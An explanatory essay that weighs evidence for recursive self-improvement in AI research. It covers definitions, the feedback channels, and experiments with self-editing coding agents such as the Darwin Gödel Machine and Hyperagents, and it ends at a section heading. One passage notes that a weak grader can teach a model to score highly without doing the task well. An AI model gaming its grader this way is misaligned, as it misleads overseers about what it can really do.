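*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects about 60 years of definitions of recursive self-improvement and related ideas. According to a note from METR, which measures AI systems' capabilities, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. Cunningham and colleagues avoid using the term technically and instead define four separate ideas.

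The weakest claim is that a feedback loop exists, in which what a system produces becomes an input to what it produces later. This has long been true of AI.

A stronger claim is that AI can do the research alone. Cunningham and colleagues call this "R&D automatability" and say it arrives when AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company might keep its researchers even then, because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. Cunningham's collection also includes three milestones for degrees of autonomy, which the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2026. At "adequacy", AI systems can just barely keep a field going without people. At "parity", removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people would. At "supremacy", the work would go better without people. In June 2026 Anthropic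 said that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people.

The third claim is that acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay constant. This doesn't follow from the second claim. A company could automate all of its research and still slow down if the difficulty of finding new improvements grew faster than the ability of its AI researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration could also begin while people still did some of the work, if the feedback through the automated part were strong enough. Faster AI progress alone doesn't establish the claim, because AI companies have also been adding chips and staff.

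The most extreme claim is that capability grows without limit in a finite time, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion. Chalmers quotes a simple version that Yudkowsky published in 1996 and no longer endorses. In it, AI systems as capable as people take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and so on. These periods add up to four years, so computer speed would double infinitely many times in that span.

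A person can believe in self-sustaining acceleration without believing that infinite output in a finite time is physically possible. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish that outcome from growth rates that rise without bound but are finite at every moment. Yudkowsky's example also requires each doubling to be shorter than the last by the same proportion. If each doubling included one month that no researcher could shorten, output would no longer become infinite in a finite time, and speed could at most double about once a month, which would still be extraordinarily fast. Exponential growth can also be slow, as in a savings account that pays 1% interest, and Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) warns in a blog post against treating all exponential growth as an explosion.

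### What the "self" is

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026), Salvaggio asked what the "self" in the term refers to. The definitions Cunningham collected give different answers. In 2007, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described a single system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself. In Anthropic's definition, a system builds its successor, so the model that does the work is replaced rather than changed. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, also describes a more "prosaic" version, in which the productivity of the AI companies compounds. In that version the self is an entire company, including its staff and chips.

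The three conditions for self-reference can be met without a single self that persists, as long as the successor takes over the research. But the meaning of a claim about self-improvement depends on what counts as the self. If an AI company accelerates because it has hired more people and bought more chips, the company may have improved itself in Clark's sense, even though its models contributed very little.

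Salvaggio focuses mainly on where the loop gets the signal that one version is better than another. He compares a completely closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. He also points out that AI agents often run as many copies of the same model, so they may lack the variety that improvement needs. The comparison doesn't settle much, because a loop can also take in new information by running experiments.

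Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which it also changes the standard or the process of improvement. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed are about the bounded kind. In most published work, then, the standard for deciding which version is better lies outside the system, and making the system a better researcher does not automatically improve that standard.

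## The channels by which results return to research capacity

A result of AI research can raise the capacity to do more of it through several channels. Some make each AI researcher better, some let a company run more of them, and some make experiments cheaper. Every channel is a chain of steps, and part of the gain may disappear at each step. Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its steps. If a discovery improves a tool by 20%, and each of the next two steps passes on half of the improvement, the researchers gain only 5%.

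Five channels run entirely through software, while two others pass through chip factories and customers.

### Research code and agents

The shortest channel starts when a company gives its staff a better model. They put it into the scaffold they already use, and it writes, runs and debugs more of the experiments for the next model. Agents can also write tools that later agents use.

Anthropic sorts its employees' coding sessions by difficulty and tracks how often Claude succeeds. On the most open-ended tasks, which have no clear specification, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Another Claude model decided whether each session had succeeded, so the rate depends partly on how accurately that model judged.

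Some of this gain doesn't reach the research. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But the median respondent in a March poll of 130 people on the company's research teams estimated producing only about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures are probably too high. They cover different groups and use different baselines, so the gap between them doesn't exactly measure the loss, but it makes sense that code would grow faster than useful output.

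People use the extra capacity from AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing it estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have spent that much of an engineer's time on it, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's work.

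Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic, which now has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change as well. In a test on old code, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that expert engineers had missed and that had caused past incidents on claude.ai.

The agents' experiments still need chips, so this channel should work best for research that relies on many small experiments whose mistakes are easy to spot.

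### Training and kernel efficiency

If a company finds a cheaper way to train models, it can train the same model sooner, train a better one for the same cost, or run more experiments. Researchers measure this progress as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues give one simple measure, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months.

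AI systems have made some of their best-documented contributions by improving kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). Two kernels can do the same arithmetic at different speeds because one leaves the chip waiting for data.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a coding agent that can search for faster kernels. A person gives it a description of the problem, a starting program and an automatic test that scores new versions. Two of Google's Gemini models then suggest changes to the code, a fast one to try many ideas and a more powerful one to make better suggestions. The system runs and scores each new program, stores it in a database, and gives the models promising programs to build on in later rounds.

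Google applied AlphaEvolve to a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. Because the matrices are large, the kernel divides them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip. Engineers used to search for a good size for each shape or spend months writing rules to choose one. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule and timed each candidate on real chips. The engineers gave it half of the shapes they had collected and kept the other half to check that the rule generalized.

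The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average but reduced Gemini's total training time by only 1%. If the kernel's running time fell to 1/1.23 of its original value, and this saved 1% of the total, then the kernel originally took up about 5% of the training time. By Amdahl's law, that share is the most that any speedup of the kernel could have saved.

A 1% saving equals about four days of progress at the average rate since 2019. Google would need about 69 savings of this size to halve Gemini's training time. That may be possible, because much of the progress in AI comes from many small gains, and AlphaEvolve reduced the work on this one from months to days. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, although AI research uses only part of them.

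The gains can be much larger when the starting code is worse. Google DeepMind's 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, reports that the payments company Klarna used the agent to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Experts had probably left much less room for improvement in Gemini's code.

AlphaEvolve also needs a good way to score solutions. Engineers can mostly score a kernel by its running time, but solutions to other problems are harder to score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the agent produced valid solutions. Preparing the search therefore took up some of the time saved by automating it.

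Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude repeatedly rewrites the code, runs it and times it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

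This doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times faster. The company warns that the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. For example, if the starting code kept the chip busy only 2% of the time, removing all the waiting would make it 50 times faster. If Anthropic's real training code already kept its chips busy half of the time, doing the same would only double the speed. A large training run also has to coordinate thousands of chips, while a program that trains a small model has far less coordination to do.

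The task is better evidence of Claude's ability than of the savings it can find in real training code. Every model starts from the same code, so the rise from 3 to 52 shows that Claude has become much better at this sort of optimisation. It now achieves far more than a skilled person does in a working day. But if people and earlier models have already found most of the savings in the real code, even a very good optimiser will find few more.

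### Inference efficiency

When inference takes less compute, a company can run more AI researchers on the same chips. AlphaEvolve also made the attention kernel, which lets a model relate each token to others in the text, up to 32.5% faster in one configuration. As with training, the whole model speeds up by less, because attention is only part of the calculation.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) collects estimates of the overall rate of software progress. One analysis found that the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021. This probably overstates software progress, because chips also became cheaper and companies may have accepted lower profits. Another found that the efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012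 and 2023, but it left out improvements in post-training and scaffolds. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and inference efficiency. This figure is a rough compromise between two different measures, and the data are now old.

Suppose that a company has 100 units of computing power for research. It uses 20 of them to run 10,000 AI researchers and the other 80 for their experiments. If inference becomes twice as efficient, the company can do one of two things:

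- It can run 20,000 AI researchers on the same 20 units. Each of them then gets half as much experimental compute as before.
- It can keep 10,000 AI researchers, run them on 10 units and move the other 10 to experiments. Experimental compute then rises from 80 units to 90, or by 12.5%.

Halving the cost of AI researchers doesn't double the research they produce unless they can do it without more experiments. Eth and Davidson estimate that the company could run 40,000 AI researchers after a year, each with a quarter as much compute for experiments as a researcher had originally. If training also became four times more efficient, each researcher could still run as many of the old experiments as before. But they may need larger experiments by then, because the models they are trying to improve have grown.

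The trend also describes the cost of a fixed level of performance. After a year, the company could afford four times as many researchers of last year's quality, but it would probably prefer to use its newest model, which may cost more to run. It could also use some of the saving to let each researcher think for longer instead of adding more researchers. That would improve the research, especially if many copies of the same model would have the same ideas.

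Eth and Davidson still expect that, soon after AI can do all of the research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human AI researchers today. They recognise that a fixed supply of computing power would limit how many experiments can run in parallel, but they think more efficient experiments could offset this.

### Training material

Models can also produce practice problems, grades and environments for training their successors. Unlike a faster kernel, these directly affect what the next model learns.

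In a simple version, a model attempts each problem many times, a checker discards the wrong answers, and developers train the model on the rest. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. This gives the developers a correct solution that the model would rarely have found on its first try, and training on many such solutions makes the model more likely to succeed. The drawback is that they have to run the model 50 times for each problem.

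AlphaEvolve often needs a long search to find a good program. Its developers suggested in 2025 that they could train the next Gemini models on the results of these searches. Those models might then produce similar programs with less searching, and a new AlphaEvolve built on them could start its next search from a better position.

According to Chen and colleagues, self-training works where software can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and gets worse where it can't. They rank the checks from formal verifiers, such as software that checks every step of a proof, down to a model's evaluation of its own work. Demonstrated improvements tend to follow this ranking. Training with a weaker grader can also teach a model to get high scores without doing the task well, and such faults may pass to later models.

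Relying on tasks that are easy to check limits how much training can improve AI researchers. A test can show within seconds whether a program works, but developers may need months and a large training run to learn whether an idea for a new model works. They can therefore make thousands of coding exercises much more easily than as many exercises in choosing a research project. A model trained on such tasks may become an excellent programmer but improve much less at choosing what to study.

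Published figures measure the quantity of this material better than its effect. One employee made a thousand environments with AI tools, for example, which shows that they have become easy to make but not how much they improved the next model. Researchers also disagree about how much a shortage of good data would matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite some who expect a shortage to hold back progress, and others who find that most algorithmic progress acts like an increase in data, which would make a shortage less likely.

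### Research ideas and judgement

Using models to devise better training methods is the channel closest to what Good imagined, but there is less evidence for it than for the other software channels.

AI systems can already find useful designs when people set up the search. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and can help detect misuse. Starting from a simple probe, AlphaEvolve closed about half the gap in test error between that probe and the best possible performance.

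AlphaEvolve came up with many of the ideas, but the researchers still had plenty to do, including much of the work of judging whether those ideas worked. They designed the environment, tried a small run and checked the resulting probes on data that AlphaEvolve had not used. When the probes did worse on that data than their scores had suggested, the researchers had to work out why. They then started a larger run and often had to fix computing bottlenecks that appeared in it.

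Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had gone in an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the person or the model had chosen better. It rated the model's suggestion better in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and in 64% for Claude Mythos Preview, a later release.

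The researchers had done badly at these moments. In a separate set of 127 moments where the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both figures apply to Mythos Preview, more than about two thirds of people's decisions would have to be detours for it to beat them more than half the time. Most researchers presumably take fewer detours than that.

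The judge could also see what happened after the person's decision, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have sounded sensible and still led to a worse detour. The rise from 51% to 64% is still some evidence of progress, since all the models were tested on the same moments, but it doesn't show that Claude could direct a research project.

A company that already has more ideas than it can test would also gain little from another hundred of the same quality, but better judgement about which ones to test could help it a great deal. Anthropic reports that its staff's work with AI has produced an explosion of ideas, tools and initiatives, far more than it has the capacity to pursue. If one in ten of the ideas a company tests works, it has to run about ten tests to find a success. If a better researcher can raise this to one in five, it needs only about five tests, and the same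 chips produce twice as many successes. Better judgement could therefore partly make up for a shortage of experimental compute.

### AI-assisted chip design

Better chips would provide more computing power for training, inference and experiments. AI systems already help design them, though the best-known example is also the most disputed.

In 2021, Google researchers published a paper in *Nature* on the method they later named AlphaChip. It uses reinforcement learning to decide where the large components of a chip should go, a task called macro placement. Designers want to keep the wires between components short because long wires can slow a chip and increase its power use. AlphaChip places one large component at a time and learns from the quality of the finished layout. The paper claimed that the method could produce a layout in under six hours that was as good as or better than those made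 by human experts, who might need days or weeks. Google has used the method for its own AI chips, called TPUs.

Other specialists doubted these claims. *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, a 2024 critique by the chip-design researcher Igor Markov, argued that the Google team had withheld important steps of the method and most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. The six-hour figure also excluded the time spent training AlphaChip beforehand on 20 other chip sections.

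Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compared Google's AlphaChip with several alternatives on public designs. They completed the wiring with a commercial tool so that they could measure the finished layouts rather than estimate the results. On three of the designs, AlphaChip's layouts needed 9% to 44% more wire than those of a commercial program. AlphaChip did slightly better on one of the three, and worse on the other two, than simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and gradually becomes more selective about which ones it keeps.

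The Google researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that AlphaChip was already in wide use and that Markov had not disclosed co-authoring one of the papers he reviewed. They also objected that an earlier comparison by Cheng and colleagues had skipped the training on other chips and used much less computing power. Cheng and colleagues then studied Google's newer guidance on this training, but they say nobody has yet confirmed how well the training works or whether the method scales to larger designs.

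One outside expert told Communications of the ACM that Google could run the public benchmarks itself if AlphaChip worked. This seems the simplest way to settle whether it does. Google's use of AlphaChip shows that the layouts are good enough for real chips, but a company can use a tool for years without knowing whether another would have done better. The evidence that AlphaChip has given AI researchers more computing power is therefore weak.

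Later work has tried to correct some of the method's weaknesses. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that AlphaChip needs a lot of training, and that a good layout depends on much more than wire length, including how easily the wires fit and how power reaches each part. It tries to infer a better way to score layouts from those made by human experts, so people would still supply the standard even if software did the placement. In 2026 an executive at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, said that reinforcement learning had not really worked out for the core algorithms, though his company has an interest in the question.

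In 2025 AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU, and Google's chip designers checked the change. Other software used later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the chip might have had it anyway. According to Google DeepMind, by May 2026 engineers regularly used AlphaEvolve to optimise new TPUs, and one of its circuits had gone into the silicon. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 announcement gave a figure for the power or area saved.

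Even a good chip design has to be fully developed and manufactured before researchers can use it. AI may speed up some of this work. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon, several times faster. But faster simulations don't make the factory run faster, and new chips help researchers only once their company has installed enough of them.

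### Revenue that buys computing power and data

A better model can also bring in more money, which its developer can spend on chips, data and staff. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their economic models because it might relieve bottlenecks that better software alone could not. They also point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing computing power. If so, money from customers may be helping the other channels work as well as they do.

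How much computing power a company gains from a better model depends on how it pays for computing, what chips cost, and where the new revenue comes from. Suppose that a better model raises a company's revenue by 20%. If revenue pays for half of the company's computing, investors pay a fixed amount for the rest, and the company spends the same share of its revenue on computing as before, its computing budget rises by 10%. If other companies are bidding for the same chips, prices may rise, and the larger budget will then buy less than 10% more chips. Some of the new revenue may also have come from a competitor, which now has less to spend. In that case, computing power shifts from one company to another, and the field as a whole doesn't gain much.

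The revenue channel also requires customers to want the improvement, so it depends on broad capabilities, while the software channels can work with narrow ones. Investors may pay for chips before the revenue arrives if they expect the next model to be popular.

Cunningham and colleagues say that one of the biggest unknowns AI companies could help resolve is how research spending is divided among people, data, experimental compute and inference. Outsiders can see that companies use revenue to buy chips but can't estimate how much research capacity a given improvement pays for without these figures. Anthropic suggests that progress could also run into limits on chip manufacturing, electricity grids or the connections between chips, and a company can't remove these quickly by spending more.

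### How the channels compare

Only some of these channels meet the strict definition of self-reference, which requires a result to make the researcher itself better at research in general. Ideas for better training methods can do this, and so can training material if it teaches the model skills that are useful across research and not just in coding. A new coding tool for agents meets the definition only partly. A faster training kernel doesn't change the model's abilities unless the company uses the saving to train a more capable model.

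Cheaper inference, better chips and higher revenue do not meet the definition, because they provide more researchers or more computing power without making any researcher more able. They are also less specific to AI research, since a biology laboratory could use cheaper inference to run more agents. These channels may still speed up AI research a great deal, but they don't support the argument that better researchers will learn to remove the remaining bottlenecks. That argument depends mostly on training material and research judgement, where there is still little evidence of general improvement.

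| Channel | What it improves | Main effect | Meets the strict definition? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research code and agents | Writing, running and debugging experiments | Better researchers, mainly at coding | Partly | Good for coding; weak for overall research progress |
| Training and kernel efficiency | The cost of training a model | Cheaper experiments | Only if the savings go into a more capable model | Good for individual kernels; the known effect on Gemini's training is small |
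| Inference efficiency | The cost of running a model | More researchers | No | Moderate; costs have fallen quickly, but not only because of software |
| Training material | What the next model learns | Better researchers | Yes, if the skills carry over to research in general | Good for mathematics and code; weak for research judgement |
| Research ideas and judgement | Methods and the choice of experiments | Better researchers, and cheaper experiments per success | Yes, if the ideas improve the next model | Weak; small tests that people set up |
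| AI-assisted chip design | The supply of computing power | More researchers and cheaper experiments | No | Weak; specialists dispute AlphaChip's advantage |
| Revenue | Money for chips, data and staff | More researchers and more experiments | No | Good that the loop exists; weak on its size |

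## Fast loops that improve the agent around a fixed model

The channels differ in speed as well as in what they improve, and a new scaffold takes effect much sooner than a new pretraining method. The fastest loop won't necessarily produce the fastest progress, because progress also depends on how much each cycle improves the agent and how long the improvements can continue.

### Cycle time and growth

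A loop's cycle time is the time from starting to look for an improvement until the improved system is doing research, including time spent on ideas that fail. It may be hours or days for a scaffold, and is usually months for a newly pretrained model.

If every cycle multiplies research ability by the same factor, the loop grows at this rate:

yearly growth rate = ln(gain per cycle) / (cycle time in years)

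Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a gain of 2% counts as a factor of 1.02. A rate of 0.69 means ability doubles in a year, and 1.39 means it quadruples. The formula holds only until the loop reaches its ceiling, where no further change of the same kind helps.

Suppose that improvements to a scaffold make an agent 2% more able each week. The growth rate is then 52 × ln(1.02), or about 1.03 per year, enough to multiply ability by 2.8 in a year. But if the best possible scaffold would make the agent only 1.5 times as able as it was at first, the agent reaches that limit after ln(1.5)/ln(1.02) weeks, or about 20. Raising the weekly gain to 5% would only make it reach the same limit sooner, after about 8 weeks.

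A slower loop might retrain the model and double its capability every six months. In week 20, it has not yet produced a new model, and the agent with the improved scaffold is 50% ahead. The first new model arrives in week 26. After two years and four doublings, the latest model is 16 times as capable as the original.

These numbers are invented, but several experiments suggest how much a real scaffold can help and how soon the gains run out.

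### How a scaffold rewrites itself

A coding agent's scaffold is itself a program, so the agent can edit it as it would edit any other code. A typical loop has five steps:

1. The agent, or another model, looks at tasks that the agent failed and proposes a change, such as a tool that replaces one line of a file instead of the whole file.
2. The agent writes the change into a copy of its own code.
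3. Separate software runs the copy on a set of test tasks and scores it.
4. The software keeps the copy if it meets some standard, and otherwise discards it.
5. The software picks one of the versions it has kept to make the next change.

Chen and colleagues point out that changes to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely, but an agent that only revises its answers loses the benefit when the task ends.

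In a simpler design, the original agent makes every change. That can still produce better agents, but the original agent never gets better at making changes. A self-editing agent has an advantage over this design only if its changes also make it better at improving agents, which a higher score on the test tasks doesn't prove.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program they called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver prompts a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then gave the improver its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how good a solution it produced for a separate problem.

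The puzzle used strings of ten bits. A hidden rule picks out some of the positions, and each string's label depends on whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Some labels are wrong. With OpenAI's GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles started at about 61% and rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 proposed several well-known search methods, such as keeping a list of the best solutions so far and trying to improve each one.

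The weaker GPT-3.5 started slightly higher, at 65%, but got worse on average. Only 3 of its 25 runs gained 3% or more. Its ideas were generally reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong. Some changes did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the improver, which then had to make the next change. In the formula, the average gain per cycle was a factor below 1, whose logarithm is negative, so a shorter cycle would only have made the improver deteriorate sooner.

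Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better GPT-4 improvers after four rounds and tested it on five new problems. It beat the original improver on all five, raising the score from 21% to 75% on satisfying logical formulas, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on assigning facilities to locations.

The improver had therefore become better at improving programs in general. The new problems did not test whether it had also become better at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues caution that an improver can get better at ordinary tasks without getting better at optimising itself.

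### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a coding agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files.

Their software keeps an archive of agents and chooses one as the parent of the next, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of the parent's failures and describes one improvement, which the parent writes into its own code. The new agent then attempts 10 coding tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Promising agents attempt more tasks, which gives a more accurate estimate of their scores.

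On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software, the software ran 80 rounds in about two weeks, producing a new agent roughly every four hours, at a cost of about $22,000. The best score rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

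An agent that already solves half of SWE-bench can at most double its score, so it can't keep multiplying that score by 2.5 every two weeks. At that rate, the score would be about 20 billion times higher after a year.

To find out how much self-improvement contributed, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. It reached 39% on SWE-bench, so 19 of the 30 percentage points could be gained without improving the agent that made the changes. The other 11 points are evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. A more direct sign is that 51% of the agents they produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made the changes.

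This evidence is encouraging but limited. Producing an agent that still works is a low standard, and the self-improving run cost more than twice as much as the comparison run, which cost about $10,000. The agents also could not edit the procedure for deciding what to change.

The archive mattered even more than self-improvement. When the software kept only the latest working agent, the score reached just 23%, because one bad change made all later progress harder. With the archive, the software could return to older agents or build on one whose score had temporarily dropped. The best agent's ancestors included two such drops.

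### Hyperagents and other successors

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is also better at rewriting coding agents. That is plausible for coding, but an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't necessarily get better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore combines two agents in one program. A task agent does the work, and a meta agent can rewrite the whole program, including itself.

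They developed these hyperagents on two tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. They then moved the hyperagents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent and measured how much it could improve the task agent in 50 rounds. This tests the ability to improve agents separately from the ability to do the task.

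The original meta agent achieved a median improvement of zero over five runs, while the hyperagents from the earlier tasks raised grading accuracy from 0 to 63%. Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which improved accuracy by 62 percentage points when moved alone, compared with 10 for the task agent. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to the same earlier tasks gave no improvement when moved to grading. The hyperagents had written themselves tools for tracking scores and a memory of which changes had worked, both useful for improving almost any agent.

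This is the clearest evidence from these experiments that a self-editing agent can become better at improving agents. The size of the gain is misleading, though, because the first grader scored zero only for giving its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that. When Zhang and colleagues started instead from a good grader designed by people, the hyperagent raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

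The advantage also mostly disappeared in a longer test, in which experienced and new hyperagents both kept rewriting themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task. The experienced ones reached 64% and the new ones 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience sped up early progress but did not clearly raise the final score, so the paper doesn't claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

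The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, so it selects more directly for agents that are good at producing better ones. Live-SWE-Agent edits its own tools while working on a software problem. This shortens the cycle further, because a new tool can help with the same task the agent wrote it for.

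### Automated search over small training runs

The same cycle of proposing, testing and keeping changes can improve the code that trains a model. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which does this for a small language model. A coding agent edits one file, which contains the model's design and training procedure, and trains the model for five minutes. It keeps the change if the model gets better at predicting text outside its training data.

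Because every run takes the same time, the agent can change almost anything, including the size of the model, and still make a fair comparison. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. In one session that Garry's List describes, the agent kept 15 improvements from 83 experiments.

Karpathy also let an agent work for two days on nanochat, his own code for training small language models. It ran about 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, according to Fortune (2026). gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the gains added up and that the changes also worked on a larger model. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the time needed to train that model to the level of GPT-2 fell by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is about six weeks of progress at the average rate since 2019.

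The larger model was still fairly small, so this is weak evidence about frontier models. Some gains from one session also failed to appear in the next, and Karpathy called such results fragile. This may be because the agent scored hundreds of changes on the same text, and some did well by chance or because they suited that text.

Progress on such a task can slow sharply. *Recursive self-improvement*, by Metacritic Capital, quotes a history of attempts to train the smallest version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Between early 2024 and January 2025, programmers cut the time from 45 minutes to 3, making training 15 times faster. By October 2025 they had cut it to 2 minutes 20 seconds, only another 1.3 times faster. But nearly all of that later gain came in the last three months, after half a year with little progress. A loop that has stopped improving may therefore be temporarily short of new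 ideas and still be able to improve further.

Autoresearch can test an idea in five minutes, but its cycle time is much longer. The model it trains is far too small to do research, and the agent that edits the code doesn't change. A person writes the agent's instructions. The discoveries would produce a better AI researcher only if somebody used them to train the agent's successor.

### Why the gains come in spurts

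Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons to expect temporary spurts from AI that is good at only some kinds of improvement.

The part that a fast loop improves may already be close to a natural limit. If a kernel runs at 50% of the highest speed that the chip allows, its speed can only double, and improving it by 2% a week would reach that limit in 35 weeks. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands and may have much further to go, so the size of a spurt of progress depends heavily on what AI is improving.

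The other reason is that a neglected part can come to dominate the cost, as in the earlier example where AI could improve only one of the two processes that a system needs. Because their computing costs add up and efficiency is the inverse of cost, the overall efficiency A is given by:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

A1 is the efficiency of the process that AI doesn't improve, and A2 is the efficiency of the process that AI does improve. If A1 is 5 and A2 is 1.25, then 1/A is 0.2 + 0.8, so A is 1. Out of every 100 units of computing power, the first process uses 20 and the second uses 80. The table shows what happens if AI repeatedly doubles A2.

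| Doublings of A2 | Cost of the improved process | Cost of the neglected process | Total cost | Overall efficiency | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 1.67 | 67% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 2.50 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 3.33 | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 4.00 | 20% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 | 4.44 | 11% |

AI is just as successful at the fifth doubling as at the first, but the whole system gains much less from it. The neglected process now accounts for 89% of the cost, and overall efficiency can never exceed five times its starting level. Someone who saw only the first two doublings might easily mistake them for the start of lasting rapid growth.

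Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making inference more efficient, and less with new architectures, which are harder to check. The experiments above fit this pattern, since software could quickly score each one. If fast loops keep improving the parts that are easy to test, a growing share of the remaining work will be on parts whose tests take a lot of time and compute.

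### How a new model changes the ceiling

How much a scaffold can help also depends on the model inside it. A more capable model might make better use of the same tools, or it might no longer need them. The experiments with the Darwin Gödel Machine include examples of both.

Its best SWE-bench agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19% for the same model in the original scaffold. The self-written improvements still helped after the switch, and they helped more than they had with the older model.

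The best agent on Polyglot had been developed with OpenAI's o3-mini. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that agent scored 36.8%, hardly better than the 35.6% Claude scored in the original scaffold. The original scaffold with Claude also beat the best self-edited scaffold with o3-mini, which scored 30.7%, so in this case switching models helped more than 80 rounds of self-editing did.

Whether scaffold improvements keep their value when the model is replaced matters a great deal over several generations. In the worked example, retraining alone made the model 16 times as able in two years. If each new model makes the old scaffold improvements redundant but leaves room for new ones worth a factor of 1.5, the agent reaches 24 times its original ability about 20 weeks later. If the old improvements keep their value and each model leaves room for another factor of 1.5, the agent's ability triples every six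 months and reaches 81 times its original level in two years. In both cases, the scaffold loop reaches its ceiling about 20 weeks after each new model arrives, six weeks before the next one.

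## Slow loops that retrain the model

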